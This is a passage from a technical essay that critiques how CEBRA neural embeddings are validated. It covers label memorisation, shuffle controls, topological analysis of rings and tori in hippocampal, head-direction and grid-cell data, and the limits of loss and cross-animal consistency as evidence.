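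The criticism of the paper was withdrawn in the corrections, but the observation still holds. "Small" here includes CEBRA's own example recordings, since Graving used those. A ring of training points is therefore weak evidence that the activations carry information about the label, unless the encoder is too small to have memorised the label.

Graving found structure where Schneider and colleagues found none mainly because Graving used larger encoders and trained them for longer. The difference in what they shuffled probably matters too. With intact labels, the "time_delta" steps stay small, so the pairs still describe the label's full shape, which a large encoder can memorise. The embeddings then agree with the original ones because both copy the same label.

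Shuffled activity can also leak into held-out data. If an encoder reads ten bins at a time, as CEBRA's did for the rats, two neighbouring windows share nine bins. When the activity is shuffled and the labels are left intact, these windows still have nearly the same label. An encoder that has memorised one window may therefore correctly place a held-out neighbour. With a random split of the bins, this would look like successful decoding, even though the activity is noise. Splitting the data into long blocks avoids nearly all of this leakage, and leaving a gap of ten bins between blocks removes the rest.

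Some of the advice in CEBRA's user guide makes memorisation more likely. The guide recommends at least 10,000 training steps, and more if the loss has not settled or the embedding looks like an even cloud. It also suggests more hidden units if repeated runs disagree, which was one of Graving's complaints. But an irrelevant label also tends to produce a cloud, so a user who keeps adding steps until a shape appears may just be giving the encoder time to memorise. The guide does tell users to check splits and shuffle controls, and says stopping earlier can make sense on small datasets.

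### A circle that survived a shuffle

Gao (2024), in *neuro2voc*, a master's thesis on birdsong, describes a circle that remained after shuffling. At first sight it looks like another case of structure from noise. The recordings came from one zebra finch, mostly from a brain area called LMAN, which helps to vary the song. Gao divided the activity of 75 neurons into 10-millisecond bins, labelled each bin with one of seven syllables, and trained three-dimensional embeddings with the syllable as a discrete label. Gao then trained classifiers to identify the syllable from a single point in the embedding. These are the accuracies of one of them, a random forest, in per cent:

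| Training | Offset 1 | Offset 10 | Offset 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, original order | 35.7 | 70.4 | 75.7 |
| Shuffled at the level of syllables | 35.6 | 63.7 | 64.2 |
| Shuffled at the level of samples | 25.6 | 25.2 | 27.2 |
| CEBRA-Time, no labels | 27.2 | 25.8 | 25.5 |

The circle appeared in the second row, at offsets of 10 and 20. The syllables were arranged around it in the order the bird sings them.

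The two shuffles did different things. Gao describes the first as a way "to break the natural sequence of song", which suggests that whole syllables moved together with their labels, so each bin still had the correct label. The accuracies support this reading. At an offset of 1, this shuffle made almost no difference, whereas mismatched labels would have lowered accuracy to the level in the third row.

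The second shuffle gave each bin a random label, and accuracy fell to about chance. Three syllables made up 80 per cent of the recorded singing time, so always guessing the most common one would be right at least 27 per cent of the time.

The small loss of accuracy at the larger offsets also makes sense if syllables moved as units. Gao describes the offset as the time between the two members of a positive pair, but with a discrete label, CEBRA's sampler ignores time. The offset is more likely the number of bins the encoder reads at once, since CEBRA names its encoders that way. A window of 10 or 20 bins often includes part of the next syllable. In the original order, the next syllable helps to identify the current one, but after the shuffle it is random.

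The label in *neuro2voc* listed seven syllables in no particular order, so their order around the circle must have come from the activity. The paper is therefore not an example of a shape appearing without information in the activations. Gao plausibly suggests that the order may arise because activity preparing one syllable overlaps with the end of the previous one.

The accuracies may be too high. Gao trained the encoder on 80 per cent of the data and then embedded all of the data for the classifiers. If the classifiers' test data included bins that the encoder was trained on with their labels, part of the 64 per cent could come from memorisation. CEBRA's user guide warns against this as "double dipping" and tells users to split the data before they train the encoder. The third row doesn't rule out memorisation, because if Gao scored those classifiers on the true syllables, they would have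 scored about 25 per cent even if the encoder had memorised the random labels.

### Shuffles in two studies of feeding

Published uses of CEBRA show that the details of the control matter a great deal. *A normative framework dissociates need and motivation in hypothalamic neurons* describes embeddings of 24 neurons of one type and 19 of another during three 30-second trials. The researchers trained on 70 per cent of the data, tested on the rest, and shuffled the labels for comparison. They allowed up to 100,000 training steps, ten times CEBRA's default.

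Memorising is easy under these conditions. The researchers interpolated the activity from 750 frames per trial to 3,000, so about three quarters of the frames contain no new measurement. If 3,000 is the total number of frames, the training set had 2,100. Even with the default 32 hidden units, the encoder would have about 11,000 weights, more than twice the number of coordinates needed to place 2,100 points on a sphere.

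The label causes a separate problem because it was a score that rose from 0 at the start of a trial to 5 at the end, through stages such as seeking food and touching it. Any signal that drifts steadily during a trial will predict such a score. Shuffling the score removes this rise, so drift alone would be enough to beat the shuffled control, whether or not the neurons respond to food.

*Food and water intake are regulated by distinct central amygdala circuits* instead describes a comparison with shuffled neural data. The researchers used CEBRA-Hybrid with an encoder that reads five bins, then trained a random forest to decode behaviour from the embedding. They randomly assigned 70 per cent of the data to training and 30 per cent to testing. In a random split like this, 91 per cent of the test bins are next to a training bin, and the encoder's windows for two neighbouring bins share four of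 their five bins.

They also permuted the data 1,000 times and tested each version with the random forest they had already trained. This tests whether the forest's accuracy is better than chance, but not whether the encoder memorised the labels, because the encoder never trained on the permuted data. Their decoding across animals is a better safeguard, since bins from different animals do not overlap.

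### What a valid shuffle has to keep

A good control breaks the match between activity and label and changes as little else as possible. The procedures above differ in what they break:

| Procedure | Match between activity and label | Order of the activity in time | Order of the label in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the labels bin by bin | broken | kept | broken |
| Shuffle the activity bin by bin | broken | broken | kept |
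| Move whole syllables with their labels | kept | kept within syllables | kept within syllables |
| Slide the activity along the label | broken | kept | kept |

The order in time matters because both activity and behaviour change slowly. This property is called autocorrelation, and it makes unrelated signals look related. Suppose each bin of both signals has a correlation of 0.99 with the bin before it. For a correlation between two such signals, the effective number of independent samples is about

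N · (1 − 0.99²) / (1 + 0.99²)

The 24,000 bins are equivalent to only about 240 independent samples. A linear regression on 24 neurons unrelated to the label would then explain about 10 per cent of the label's variance in the training data, and nearly as much in the test data if the test bins lie between the training bins. After a bin-by-bin shuffle of either signal, the same regression would explain about 0.1 per cent. It would therefore explain about a hundred times more variance in the real data than in the shuffled data, even though the neurons carry no information about the label.

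Shifting the activity in time relative to the label avoids this. The researcher shifts the whole recording by a random interval, much longer than either signal takes to change, and moves the part that runs past the end to the beginning. Both signals keep their autocorrelation, the encoder's windows remain intact except at the join, and the "time_delta" steps stay the same. This can fail if the behaviour repeats at regular intervals. For example, if a rat completes a lap every 20 seconds, a 20-second shift lines the activity up with the same positions again. The researcher can instead swap labels between whole trials, but this has a similar weakness if every trial follows the same course, as in the feeding experiment with the rising score.

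The rest of the procedure has to be the same for real and shuffled data. Memorisation depends on the number of samples, the size of the encoder and the length of training, so a control with a smaller encoder or fewer steps would miss it. The encoder has to train from scratch on each shuffled version, with the same split into blocks or trials. Plotting the training points as well as the held-out ones is useful, because a ring in the shuffled training data shows that the encoder can memorise at these settings. A significance test needs more than one shuffle. If the real data score better than all 19 shuffled versions, the p-value is 0.05, and with 99 versions it is 0.01.

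Even a perfect control of this kind tests only whether the label can be decoded from the activity, because any relation between the two is enough to pass it. The twelve separate neurons from the earlier example would pass, although their activity patterns form no ring.

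## Does the shape remain when the labels are left out?

The shape often remains, but training without labels does not always keep the animal's behaviour out of the embedding. The loop in the rat hippocampus embeddings remains when CEBRA trains on time alone, but time-based pairs follow the rat's route, which is itself a loop. The rings in head-direction cells and the tori in grid cells are better evidence, because they appear without any training pairs and reappear during sleep.

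### Counting loops in the rats' embeddings

The rats ran back and forth along a straight track, and the label combined position with running direction. Schneider and colleagues measured the shape of the embeddings with persistent cohomology. Like the search for loops described earlier, this method connects all points closer than a certain distance and gradually increases that distance, but it also detects enclosed cavities. Each loop or cavity appears at one distance and fills in at a larger one, and the difference between the two distances is its lifespan. Only features with long lifespans count, because random scatter also produces loops, which fill in almost immediately.

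Schneider and colleagues counted a loop only if its lifespan exceeded that of every loop in their 500 embeddings with shuffled labels, and they set a separate threshold for cavities in the same way. If the real labels were as unrelated to the activity as the shuffled ones, a loop in the real embedding would have only a 1 in 501 chance of lasting longer than every loop in the shuffled embeddings.

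Schneider and colleagues applied the procedure to 1,000 random points from embeddings with 3 to 64 dimensions. They report the Betti numbers of a ring (1, 1, 0) for both CEBRA-Behaviour and CEBRA-Time, though their methods section describes the procedure only for CEBRA-Behaviour. The shuffled embeddings gave the Betti numbers of a sphere (1, 0, 1), as points scattered evenly over the surface of a three-dimensional embedding should.

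The middle number is the most informative. The first is always at least 1, because all the points eventually join up. The last is less informative than it looks, because the shuffled embeddings cover a sphere and so also have a long-lived cavity. With the threshold as described, a real embedding that covered the sphere as evenly would usually score 0 for cavities as well.

Even the middle Betti number does not prove that a curve closes. A label with two ends can produce a nearly closed arc, such as one that covers 324 degrees of a circle of radius 1. The ends of this arc are 0.62 apart. Once the procedure connects points at that distance, a loop appears, and it lasts until the distance reaches 1.73, just as in a complete ring. The same happens with any gap smaller than a third of the circle. The distance at which the loop appears is therefore worth reporting along with the Betti numbers,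 since a large value suggests a gap.

Schneider and colleagues also used the loop to assign each point an angle, which matched the rat's position. For CEBRA-Behaviour, the match mostly confirms that training worked, since the pairs were chosen partly using position.

### What joins the two ends

The label contains no loop. Its values lie on two parallel segments, one for leftward and one for rightward runs, so their Betti numbers are 2, 0, 0. An embedding that only copied the label would consist of two separate arcs. Schneider and colleagues do not isolate what joins the arcs at both ends of the track, so the explanations below are inferences from how the method works.

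The neurons may fire similarly just before and just after a turn, because the rat is in the same place both times, next to the same water reward. A smooth encoder would then put the ends of the two arcs close together, and the loop would reflect a real similarity in the activity.

The encoder's window could also join the ends. The encoder reads ten bins at once, so nine windows at each turn contain bins from both directions. Consecutive windows share nine bins, so the encoder's output probably moves from one arc to the other in small steps. If a round trip takes ten seconds, or 400 bins, it includes 18 of these windows. At that rate, they would supply about 45 of the 1,000 points in the cohomology analysis, which could be enough to bridge both gaps.

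The sampler is a third candidate. Its "time_delta" rule can take the label change at a turn and add it to a reference anywhere on the track. When the rat turns from left to right, the change is roughly (0, −1, +1) for position, left and right. Adding this to a leftward reference in the middle of the track gives the label of a rightward run through the same spot. These pairs link the two arcs along their whole length, so they do not explain why the arcs meet at the ends.

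However, the sampler could join the ends, depending on the units of position. Suppose a leftward reference lies 4 centimetres from the left end and the sampler draws a step of 10 centimetres to the left. The target is then 6 centimetres beyond the end, where there are no bins. If position is in metres, the difference in direction adds so much distance that the sampler picks the last leftward bin. If position is in centimetres, the sampler picks a rightward bin if it is about 2 millimetres closer to the end than the last leftward bin. References from both arcs would then often share a positive near the end of the track, and a flexible encoder could close the loop even if the activity before and after a turn were quite different. The paper's description of the label does not give the units.

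Finally, the repulsion between negatives could spread the arcs over the sphere until their ends nearly meet, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Across runs, repulsion alone should join the left end of one arc to the right end of the other arc about as often as to its left end, yet repeated runs of CEBRA gave similar embeddings.

It would help to know whether the data include the turns, but the CEBRA paper leaves this unclear. It defines a trial as a round trip from one end of the track, which suggests that the turns might be included, but it does not say whether the processing removed pauses or slow movement at the ends. It refers to a script by Zhou and Wei for the details.

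Removing the turns might not remove the link. If the script cut the pauses and joined the remaining bins into one table, the last bins of a leftward run would come directly before the first bins of a rightward run. Windows spanning the join would still mix the two directions, and the sampler would still find label changes there.

Each explanation suggests a different test:

| Possible cause of the join | Test |
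|---|---|
| Similar activity before and after a turn | Compare the average activations at each end for the two directions, without an encoder |
| Windows that span a turn | Remove these windows, or use an encoder that reads one bin |
| Label changes or units in the sampler | Enter direction as a discrete label, so that both members of every positive pair have the same direction |
| Repulsion on the sphere | Check which ends meet in many separate runs |

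### Why time is not a neutral guide

CEBRA-Time produces a similar loop without position or direction labels. Schneider and colleagues took this as a sign that it had captured the main structure "independent of any label input". The model received no labels, but the order of the bins in time also contains information about behaviour, so the result may not settle whether the shape depends on that information.

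For the rats, CEBRA-Time pairs each reference with a positive taken ten bins (a quarter of a second) later. During a leftward run, the positive is usually the activity a little further left. At the left end, it comes from the start of the rightward run, and at the right end, from the start of the next leftward run. The pairs therefore link the stages of a round trip in a closed chain, including the two turns that the position-and-direction label leaves unconnected. Because the rat repeats the trip many times, the encoder can learn the chain as long as the activity at each stage is recognisable from one trip to the next.

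A ring can appear without labels even when the activity patterns are all equally far apart, as they are for the twelve separate neurons in the earlier example. If the animal keeps turning steadily in one direction, CEBRA-Time pairs each heading with the next, and the best arrangement in a plane is a ring in the order of the headings. If the animal visited the same headings in another fixed order, the ring would follow that order. If it jumped between headings at random, there would be no ring. The twelve patterns are the same in all three cases, so the ring comes from the order in which the animal visits the headings.

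CEBRA-Time's reference and positive windows are each ten bins long and start ten bins apart, so they do not overlap. This makes its result somewhat stronger, because the encoder cannot match the windows just by detecting the same spikes in both.

Proposition 7 assumes that the labels are uniformly distributed. The theory behind CEBRA-Time also assumes this of the hidden variables, which Schneider and colleagues describe in the preprint as "no inherent bias in the experimental data". A rat that stops for water at both ends of a track spends far more time there than in the middle, so data that include those pauses violate the assumption.

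CEBRA-Time is still useful as a check on CEBRA-Behaviour. If a loop appears in both modes, the position label cannot be its only cause. But both modes use the same encoder, spherical embedding and repeated route. A stronger test would remove every time-based pair that spans a turn. If the loop still closed, similar activity at the ends would be a more plausible cause, provided the encoder took only one bin as input.

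Results from other methods on the same four rats are less consistent. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Neurocognitive and Behavioral Patterns by Unsupervised Manifold Learning*, compared several label-free methods while developing their own. t-SNE and UMAP produced mostly scattered points. CEBRA produced an "indistinct circular arrangement" in two dimensions and a clearer but still scattered one in three.

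CEBRA's default similarity puts every two-dimensional embedding on a circle, even if the input is noise. If Zhou and colleagues used it, the circular arrangement in two dimensions is not evidence of a loop, and only the order of the positions around the circle could be informative.

### Rings and tori found without labels

Head-direction cells provide much clearer evidence of a ring in the activity itself. Each of these neurons fires most when the head points in one direction. In the anterodorsal nucleus of the mouse thalamus, their combined activity forms a single loop while the animal forages in an open space. Persistent homology, which gives the same counts as persistent cohomology, detects this loop in the spike counts without labels or a trained encoder. It also does not use the order of the time bins, and the mouse's path varies, so a repeated route cannot explain the loop.

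Distance along the ring then gives each moment an angle, which closely matches the measured head direction once the starting point and direction of rotation are aligned. The ring bends through many dimensions, so principal component analysis often fails to show it, and a two-dimensional plot without a ring is weak evidence that the activity has no ring.

A ring in an awake animal's neural activity could still come from the outside world. *Evaluating State Space Discovery by Persistent Cohomology in the Spatial Representation System* distinguishes between shapes that periodic inputs, such as head direction, impose on the neurons and shapes that the network generates itself. Sleep helps to separate the two because the animal lies still and receives little information about direction.

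During REM sleep, the stage associated with vivid dreams, activity in the anterodorsal nucleus forms almost the same ring as in waking. *Local origin of excitatory–inhibitory tuning equivalence in a cortical network* describes a similar result in the postsubiculum, a cortical area with many head-direction cells. The study used Isomap, which builds a map from distances measured along a network of neighbouring points. The angle around the ring at each moment was treated as a "virtual" heading. In waking, the neurons' responses to this virtual heading matched their responses to the real one. The virtual heading drifted during REM sleep without any real movement.

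The usual explanation is a continuous attractor, a network whose connections hold its activity on a continuous set of stable states. A ring produced by such a network doesn't have to copy its input exactly. The review *Continuous attractor dynamics in spatial navigation* describes experiments on the compass neurons of fruit flies in which visual cues conflicted with the fly's own movement. The peak of activity sometimes followed the cues only partly, and sometimes it jumped or became unstable.

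The ring disappears in non-REM sleep. The activity in the anterodorsal nucleus then spreads over a cone, because the overall firing rate rises and falls. The angle around the cone still corresponds to a direction, at least when firing is strong enough to read it, but states near the tip fill the hole, so no long-lived loop remains. An encoder trained to arrange these moments by angle alone would probably still produce a ring, since its training doesn't reward preserving the firing rate.

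The activity of grid cells has a more complex shape. Each cell fires at many places, which form a regular triangular pattern across the floor. Grid cells come in modules, groups of cells with the same spacing, and a module's activity can form a torus. In *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, Gardner and colleagues (2022) looked for the torus in six modules while rats rested in an opaque box. They found it in five modules during REM sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep, the deepest stage of non-REM sleep.

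Gardner and colleagues found no torus in one module in either stage, and suggest that its 72 cells may have been too few. An analysis can therefore miss a shape because the recording is too small, even if the network has that shape. Where they did find a torus, nearly all the cells fired in well-defined regions of it, so the shape is unlikely to be an accident.

The torus also appears when behaviour is one-dimensional. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* reports it in head-fixed mice running forwards on a wheel. The surface of a torus is two-dimensional, so the route alone does not explain the shape. The hippocampal loop lacks this kind of evidence, because a round trip on a track already has the shape of a loop.

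Even a shape found without labels can depend on other features of the recording. In *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology*, di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025) analysed real recordings and a simple model, and concluded that neural oscillations play a key role in making the torus appear. Shifting spike times slightly, by about 100 milliseconds, had little effect on it. A torus is therefore good evidence of organised activity, but that organisation may include shared rhythms as well as a map of space.

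### A short-term memory study that left out the stimulus

Few applications of CEBRA include a check for label artefacts. Li, Chia and colleagues (2026) included one in *Vulnerability of short-term memory in a mouse model of Alzheimer's disease*. They touched a mouse's whiskers on the left or right, waited four seconds, and rewarded it for licking on the same side. They recorded neurons in eight cortical regions in 11 mice with Alzheimer's-related mutations and 7 control mice.

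Li and colleagues assembled "pseudo-mice" to draw embeddings of the waiting period. Each pseudo-mouse had 200 neurons from every region, pooled across recording sessions. They trained CEBRA with two labels, the time since the start of the wait and the side of the touch. Left and right trials followed separate paths in the embedding in both groups of mice.

They then retrained CEBRA without the side of the touch, to rule out that this label had caused the separation. Across 25 pseudo-mice, left and right trials separated in a similar way. Li and colleagues call these models fully unsupervised, but according to their methods section, the models still received the time stamps as labels. The embedding was therefore still label-guided, with one label fewer, unlike CEBRA-Time, which uses only the order of the bins.

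The result is good evidence that the separation between left and right comes from the activity. The time stamps take the same values in left and right trials, so pairing samples by time stamp does not train the encoder to separate the two sides. At the optimum of this training, the sides would merge. They stayed separate, which suggests that the difference between them is large enough to persist even when the training does not favor it.

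The control does not test the picture's other feature, the orderly progress along each path from the start of the wait to the end. Both versions used elapsed time as a label, so training rewarded that order in both. A test of the order would also have to leave out the time stamps.

Li and colleagues also used the side of the touch before training. They combined neurons from different sessions by matching trials on side and on time within the wait. This matching cannot create a consistent difference between left and right if the neurons have none. But it removes fluctuations that neurons recorded together would share, so it can make an existing difference look clearer than it would in a single mouse.

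### When the structure disappears

Sometimes the structure appears only when labels are used. In Gao's birdsong recordings, classifiers identified most syllables from the label-guided embeddings but did little better than chance with those from the label-free CEBRA-Time. Memorised labels may explain part of the difference.

Losing the structure in this way does not prove that the label created it. CEBRA-Time preserves whatever helps predict which moments lie close together in time. That could be slow drift over the session or the animal's level of arousal, even if the activity also contains a clear code for syllables. With only three dimensions, the embedding can capture a strong slow signal and miss a weaker one.

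It is also possible to make the opposite error and read too much into a shape that remains without the labels. In the monkey reaching data, hand position was visible in the CEBRA-Time embedding as well as in the label-guided one. But a hand moves smoothly, so moments close in time are also close in position, and the time-based pairs contain much of the same information as the label.

Artificial data confirm that a label-free method can miss real structure. Besides the open wave, Zhou and Wei simulated neurons whose hidden variables formed five clusters. Their pi-VAE usually recovered both shapes, while a similar autoencoder trained without the label prior often distorted them. The pi-VAE's shapes were still reasonably accurate when Zhou and Wei left the prior out after training, so the labels had helped the model learn a better mapping from the activity to the hidden variables.

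## Do a low loss and agreement between embeddings vouch for the shape?

A low loss and close agreement between embeddings on held-out data are good evidence that a label is decodable. They are poor evidence about the shape of the activity, because an encoder can achieve both regardless of the distances between activations. Losses for different labels are also hard to compare, since each label has its own lowest possible loss.

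### Each label has its own scale

The raw loss grows with the number of negatives, so Schneider and colleagues subtract log n from it and call the result the goodness of fit. They give its range as

−KL(p‖q) ≤ L − log n ≤ 0

where L is the loss and KL(p‖q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the positives and the negatives. Lower values are better, and 0 is the value for an embedding in which all points coincide. CEBRA's software reverses the sign and reports the result in bits, so there a higher number is better. One bit equals 0.69 on the scale above.

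Subtracting log n puts different batch sizes on one scale, but it does not do the same for labels. With K equally common classes, every positive comes from the reference's own class, which supplies only 1/K of the negatives. The divergence is therefore log K, and the lower bound is −0.69 for two classes and −2.08 for eight. For an angle with von Mises positives and uniform negatives, the divergence is

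KL(p‖q) = κ · I₁(κ)/I₀(κ) − log I₀(κ)

where I₁(κ)/I₀(κ) is the average cosine of the angle between a positive and its reference. The bound is −0.21 for a loose pairing with κ = 1 and −1.54 for a tighter one with κ = 10.

Suppose a monkey reaches in eight directions, four to the left and four to the right, and its neural activity indicates only the side. With the eight directions as the label, the lowest achievable value is −0.69, which is a third of the way to the bound for that label. The same value is the bound for a two-class label, reached when neural activity perfectly predicts the class.

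The bound also depends on the sampler's settings. If the "delta" rule draws headings with a width of 0.2 radians, the bound is about −2.03. Halving the width lowers it to about −2.72, even though the neurons and the label are the same.

### What cosine similarity can reach

With cosine similarity, an embedding may be unable to reach its bound. At CEBRA's default temperature of 1, similarities lie between −1 and 1, so the loss can weight one negative at most e² (about 7.4) times as heavily as another. For separate classes, the optimum calls for an infinite ratio. The table gives the lowest goodness of fit that a three-dimensional embedding can reach:

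| Label | Lower bound | Lowest value at temperature 1 | Lowest value at temperature 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal classes | −0.69 | −0.57 | −0.69 |
| Eight equal classes | −2.08 | −0.84 | −2.08 |
| Angle, κ = 1 | −0.21 | −0.21 | −0.21 |
| Angle, κ = 10 | −1.54 | about −0.7 | −1.54 |

At a temperature of 1, the loss of a three-dimensional embedding cannot fall below about −0.84, whatever the label. It reaches that value when every positive coincides with its reference and the negatives cover the sphere evenly.

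These limits matter for the comparison of labels in the rat data. Schneider and colleagues plot training losses on an axis from 5.6 to 6.2, and log n is 6.24 for their batch size of 512. With direction as the only label, even a perfect embedding would only reach a loss of about 5.67. Position is a finer label that allows a lower loss, so its loss should be lower than direction's even if the neurons encode both variables perfectly.

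Comparing position alone with position plus direction is more informative. Adding direction lowers the bound by 0.69, but the encoder can use this to reach a lower loss only if the neurons carry information about direction. If they do not, the loss on fresh data should not change, as long as the sampler's steps in position stay the same. The lower loss that Schneider and colleagues found for the combined label is therefore reasonable evidence that the neurons encode direction as well as position.

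CEBRA's user guide says to treat a lower loss as a better fit when comparing labels. Without a correction for the bound, this advice favours labels with many distinct values.

### Comparing a loss with its own limits

It is fairer to compare each loss with the lowest loss its label allows and with the loss after a shuffle. Schneider and colleagues note that researchers can estimate this lower bound numerically when they have defined the positives and negatives themselves. They cannot do this for CEBRA-Time, because the bound depends on how the brain's hidden state changes over time, so there is no known minimum to compare a CEBRA-Time loss with.

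One practical way to find the lowest reachable loss is to train an encoder on the label instead of the activations, with the same sampler, similarity, temperature and number of dimensions. The resulting loss accounts for the limits of cosine similarity. Schneider and colleagues trained CEBRA on the rats' behaviour alone to see the structure of the label, but they used Euclidean similarity, so that loss is not a lower limit for their neural embeddings.

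The comparison can then take the form

score = (shuffled loss − real loss) / (shuffled loss − lowest reachable loss)

Suppose a label with two classes gives a goodness of fit of −0.50 and a label with eight classes gives −0.60, both at a temperature of 1. If the shuffled value is −0.02 for each, the scores are 87 per cent and 71 per cent. The encoder recovered the two-class label more completely, even though its loss is higher. Shifting the activity in time is the best shuffle here because it leaves the label, and so the lowest reachable loss, unchanged.

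All of these losses should come from held-out data, to rule out memorisation. CEBRA's documentation attributes a goodness of fit below 0 to numerical effects, but overfitting can also cause it. If held-out points scatter evenly over a sphere regardless of their labels, the loss is only slightly above log n at a temperature of 1, but about 7 above log n at a temperature of 0.1.

*Dyadic Neural Dynamics* (2025), which applies CEBRA to social neuroscience, uses the loss alongside other measures to compare labels and shuffled controls. Its "goodness of fit" is a separate measure, the share of the label's variance that the embedding explains in evaluation data. That share is easier to compare between labels because its maximum is always 100 per cent. The study did not fix the temperature, and training could lower it to 0.1. A temperature that low removes most of the limit from cosine similarity,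 but the raw losses still depend on each label's bound.

Even a score of 100 per cent would not establish the shape of the activity, because the twelve separate neurons in the earlier example can reach the same minimum loss as a flat ring of activations.

### Agreement between rats

The other common argument for an embedding is consistency, which measures how well linear regression maps one embedding onto another. Schneider and colleagues compared the four rats in pairs, using each rat once to predict every other. The table shows the average R² for each method, and the P value for its difference from CEBRA-Time:

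| Method | Agreement between rats | P value against CEBRA-Time |
|---|---|---|
| CEBRA-Behaviour | 94.3% | 0.011 |
| CEBRA-Time | 77.1% | – |
| Modified pi-VAE, given labels at test time | 74.7% | 0.999 |
| t-SNE | 67.9% | 0.48 |
| autoLFADS | 64.2% | 0.11 |
| Modified pi-VAE, no labels at test time | 53.1% | 0.0001 |
| UMAP | 41.1% | below 0.0001 |

autoLFADS is a label-free method that models the activity as the output of a dynamical system. CEBRA-Behaviour agreed significantly better than every other method. CEBRA-Time, which also uses no behavioural label, was not significantly better than t-SNE or autoLFADS, although four rats are too few to detect a moderate difference.

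Agreement was higher whenever a method used the label more directly. With the same neurons, it was 17 points higher for CEBRA-Behaviour than for CEBRA-Time, and almost 22 points higher for pi-VAE when it was given the label at test time. Some of the gain may come from capturing more clearly what the rats' brains have in common, but a shared label would raise agreement even without that.

Measuring the agreement also used the label. Different rats have no matching time bins, so Schneider and colleagues divided the track into 100 position bins for each direction and averaged each rat's embedding within each bin. If a bin was empty, they filled it from its two neighbours. The regression compared 200 averages per rat, matched by position and direction. Averaging removes most of the scatter within a bin, along with any structure unrelated to the label.

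Averaging can hide large differences between animals. Schmidt and colleagues decoded position from CEBRA-Behaviour embeddings of three of these rats, with median test errors of about 6, 11 and 12 centimetres. Two rats can have nearly identical averages even when position can be decoded much more accurately from one rat's activity than from the other's.

Schneider and colleagues also chose each method's settings to maximise agreement between repeated runs. This differs from agreement between rats, but settings that make training more repeatable probably raise both. Training one model on all the rats together raised agreement further, as expected, because the sampler then pairs similarly labelled bins from different rats and training pulls them together directly.

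### Why agreement does not depend on the neural code

The supplement by Schneider and colleagues explains why two animals can agree so well. It proves that two embeddings at the minimum of the loss differ only by a linear map, if the samples vary in enough directions. The argument goes like this:

1. Let u and v be the hidden variables behind two samples. One animal's neurons turn them into activations through a function g, and the other's through a different function g̃.
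2. Let h(u) and h̃(u) be the points where the two encoders finally place u.
3. At the minimum, the dot products h(u)·h(v) and h̃(u)·h̃(v) both equal the logarithm of p(v | u)/q(v | u) plus a term that depends only on u, apart from the temperature.
4. Neither g nor g̃ appears in that expression. The two sets of points therefore have the same dot products, so a linear map takes one onto the other.

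Schneider and colleagues conclude that consistency holds regardless of the type of recording and how the activity arises, as long as the hidden variables have the same distribution. They present this as a strength, and it is one for comparing electrodes with calcium imaging. But the distances between activations depend on g, so if agreement holds for every g, it cannot be evidence about those distances.

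In CEBRA-Behaviour, the label replaces the hidden variable and the user chooses p. Two animals with the same label, sampled in the same way, therefore meet the theorem's main condition by design. If one animal encoded heading with the twelve separate neurons and another with the overlapping ones, their embeddings would be the same ring, with an R² of 100 per cent, although only the second animal's activations form a loop. An embedding of an overhead video of the track would also agree with the rats' embeddings, since a suitable encoder could recover the rat's position and direction from the pixels.

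High agreement does not even establish that two embeddings have the same topology. Suppose the second embedding is a complete ring, and the first places the same labels in order along another curve. Linear regression then gives these values:

| First embedding | R² when predicting the ring |
|---|---|
| Straight line | 30% |
| Half circle | 84% |
| Arc of 324 degrees | 98% |
| Complete ring | 100% |

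Both arcs have two ends, unlike the ring, which has none. An average of 94.3 per cent could therefore occur with a closed loop in some rats and a gap in others.

Agreement between repeated runs on one animal is even weaker evidence, because the activity and the label are the same each time. The iTuna guide treats a score above 0.9 as a sign of reliable, reproducible embeddings and recommends checking it on training and validation data. Its example trains five models and compares each with itself as well as with the others. A model's comparison with itself always scores 1, so if the average includes all 25 comparisons, the other 20 need to average only 0.875 for the overall average to reach 0.9.

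A researcher can test whether two animals' activity has a similar shape without using the encoders. For each animal, the researcher tabulates the distances between the average activations in every pair of label bins, then correlates the two tables. The researcher can also repeat the earlier permutation test, using the same new order of label bins for both animals. If the embeddings still agree as closely on held-out data, their original order came from the label.

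### What the two numbers do establish

Schneider and colleagues can reply that the label alone produces neither a low loss nor agreement between embeddings. If the label is unrelated to the signal, the loss should stay near log n, and two embeddings trained this way should not agree.

This reply is sound for held-out data, where a low loss and agreement between embeddings are evidence that the label can be decoded in each animal. Schmidt and colleagues found errors of 40 to 50 centimetres after training with shuffled labels, far larger than with real ones. The reply is weaker for scores that include training data, as Graving's shuffled recordings showed. For their artificial data, Schneider and colleagues measured consistency across the entire dataset, 80 per cent of which was training data.

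Their recordings from the mouse visual cortex also show that a shared label does not make all embeddings agree equally. The label was the same video for every brain area, but embeddings from two separate groups of neurons in the primary visual cortex agreed significantly better with each other than with embeddings from other areas. Agreement also rose with the number of neurons. Both results make sense if agreement depends on how accurately the neurons encode the video. The theorem predicts no difference between areas when the loss is at its minimum and the frames are perfectly decodable.

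### When the label helps decoding and when it hurts

Independent benchmarks show that label guidance does not always produce a good decoder. *BrainWideBench* tested CEBRA on 29 recording sessions from 13 mice that turned a wheel to report where a visual stimulus appeared. For each session, the models trained on the first 40 per cent of trials, used the next 20 per cent for validation and faced the last 40 per cent as a test. A small neural network decoded behaviour from CEBRA's embedding. The table compares it with a linear decoder and a similar network (MLP) that both read the spike counts directly:

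| Task | Linear | MLP | CEBRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licking rate (deviance explained) | 0.151 | 0.348 | 0.327 |
| Whisker movement (R²) | 0.175 | 0.268 | 0.280 |
| Wheel speed (R²) | 0.219 | 0.329 | 0.200 |
| Right paw speed (R²) | 0.091 | 0.157 | 0.164 |
| Left paw speed (R²) | 0.084 | 0.135 | 0.121 |
| Reward or none (accuracy) | 81.3% | 87.7% | 78.0% |
| Left or right choice (accuracy) | 61.4% | 63.6% | 52.1% |
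| Stimulus contrast, five levels (accuracy) | 21.9% | 22.4% | 19.8% |

CEBRA beat the linear decoder on four of the five tasks with a continuous label, where the hybrid mode tended to do better. CEBRA lost on all three tasks with one label per trial, where the behaviour mode was often harmful.

The small number of trials is a likely reason. The training data contain only about 270 trials per session, each with a single choice attached to many similar time bins. An encoder can lower its loss by learning to recognise individual trials, which does not help with later ones. Hybrid training also has to preserve how the activity changes over time, which may limit this memorisation.

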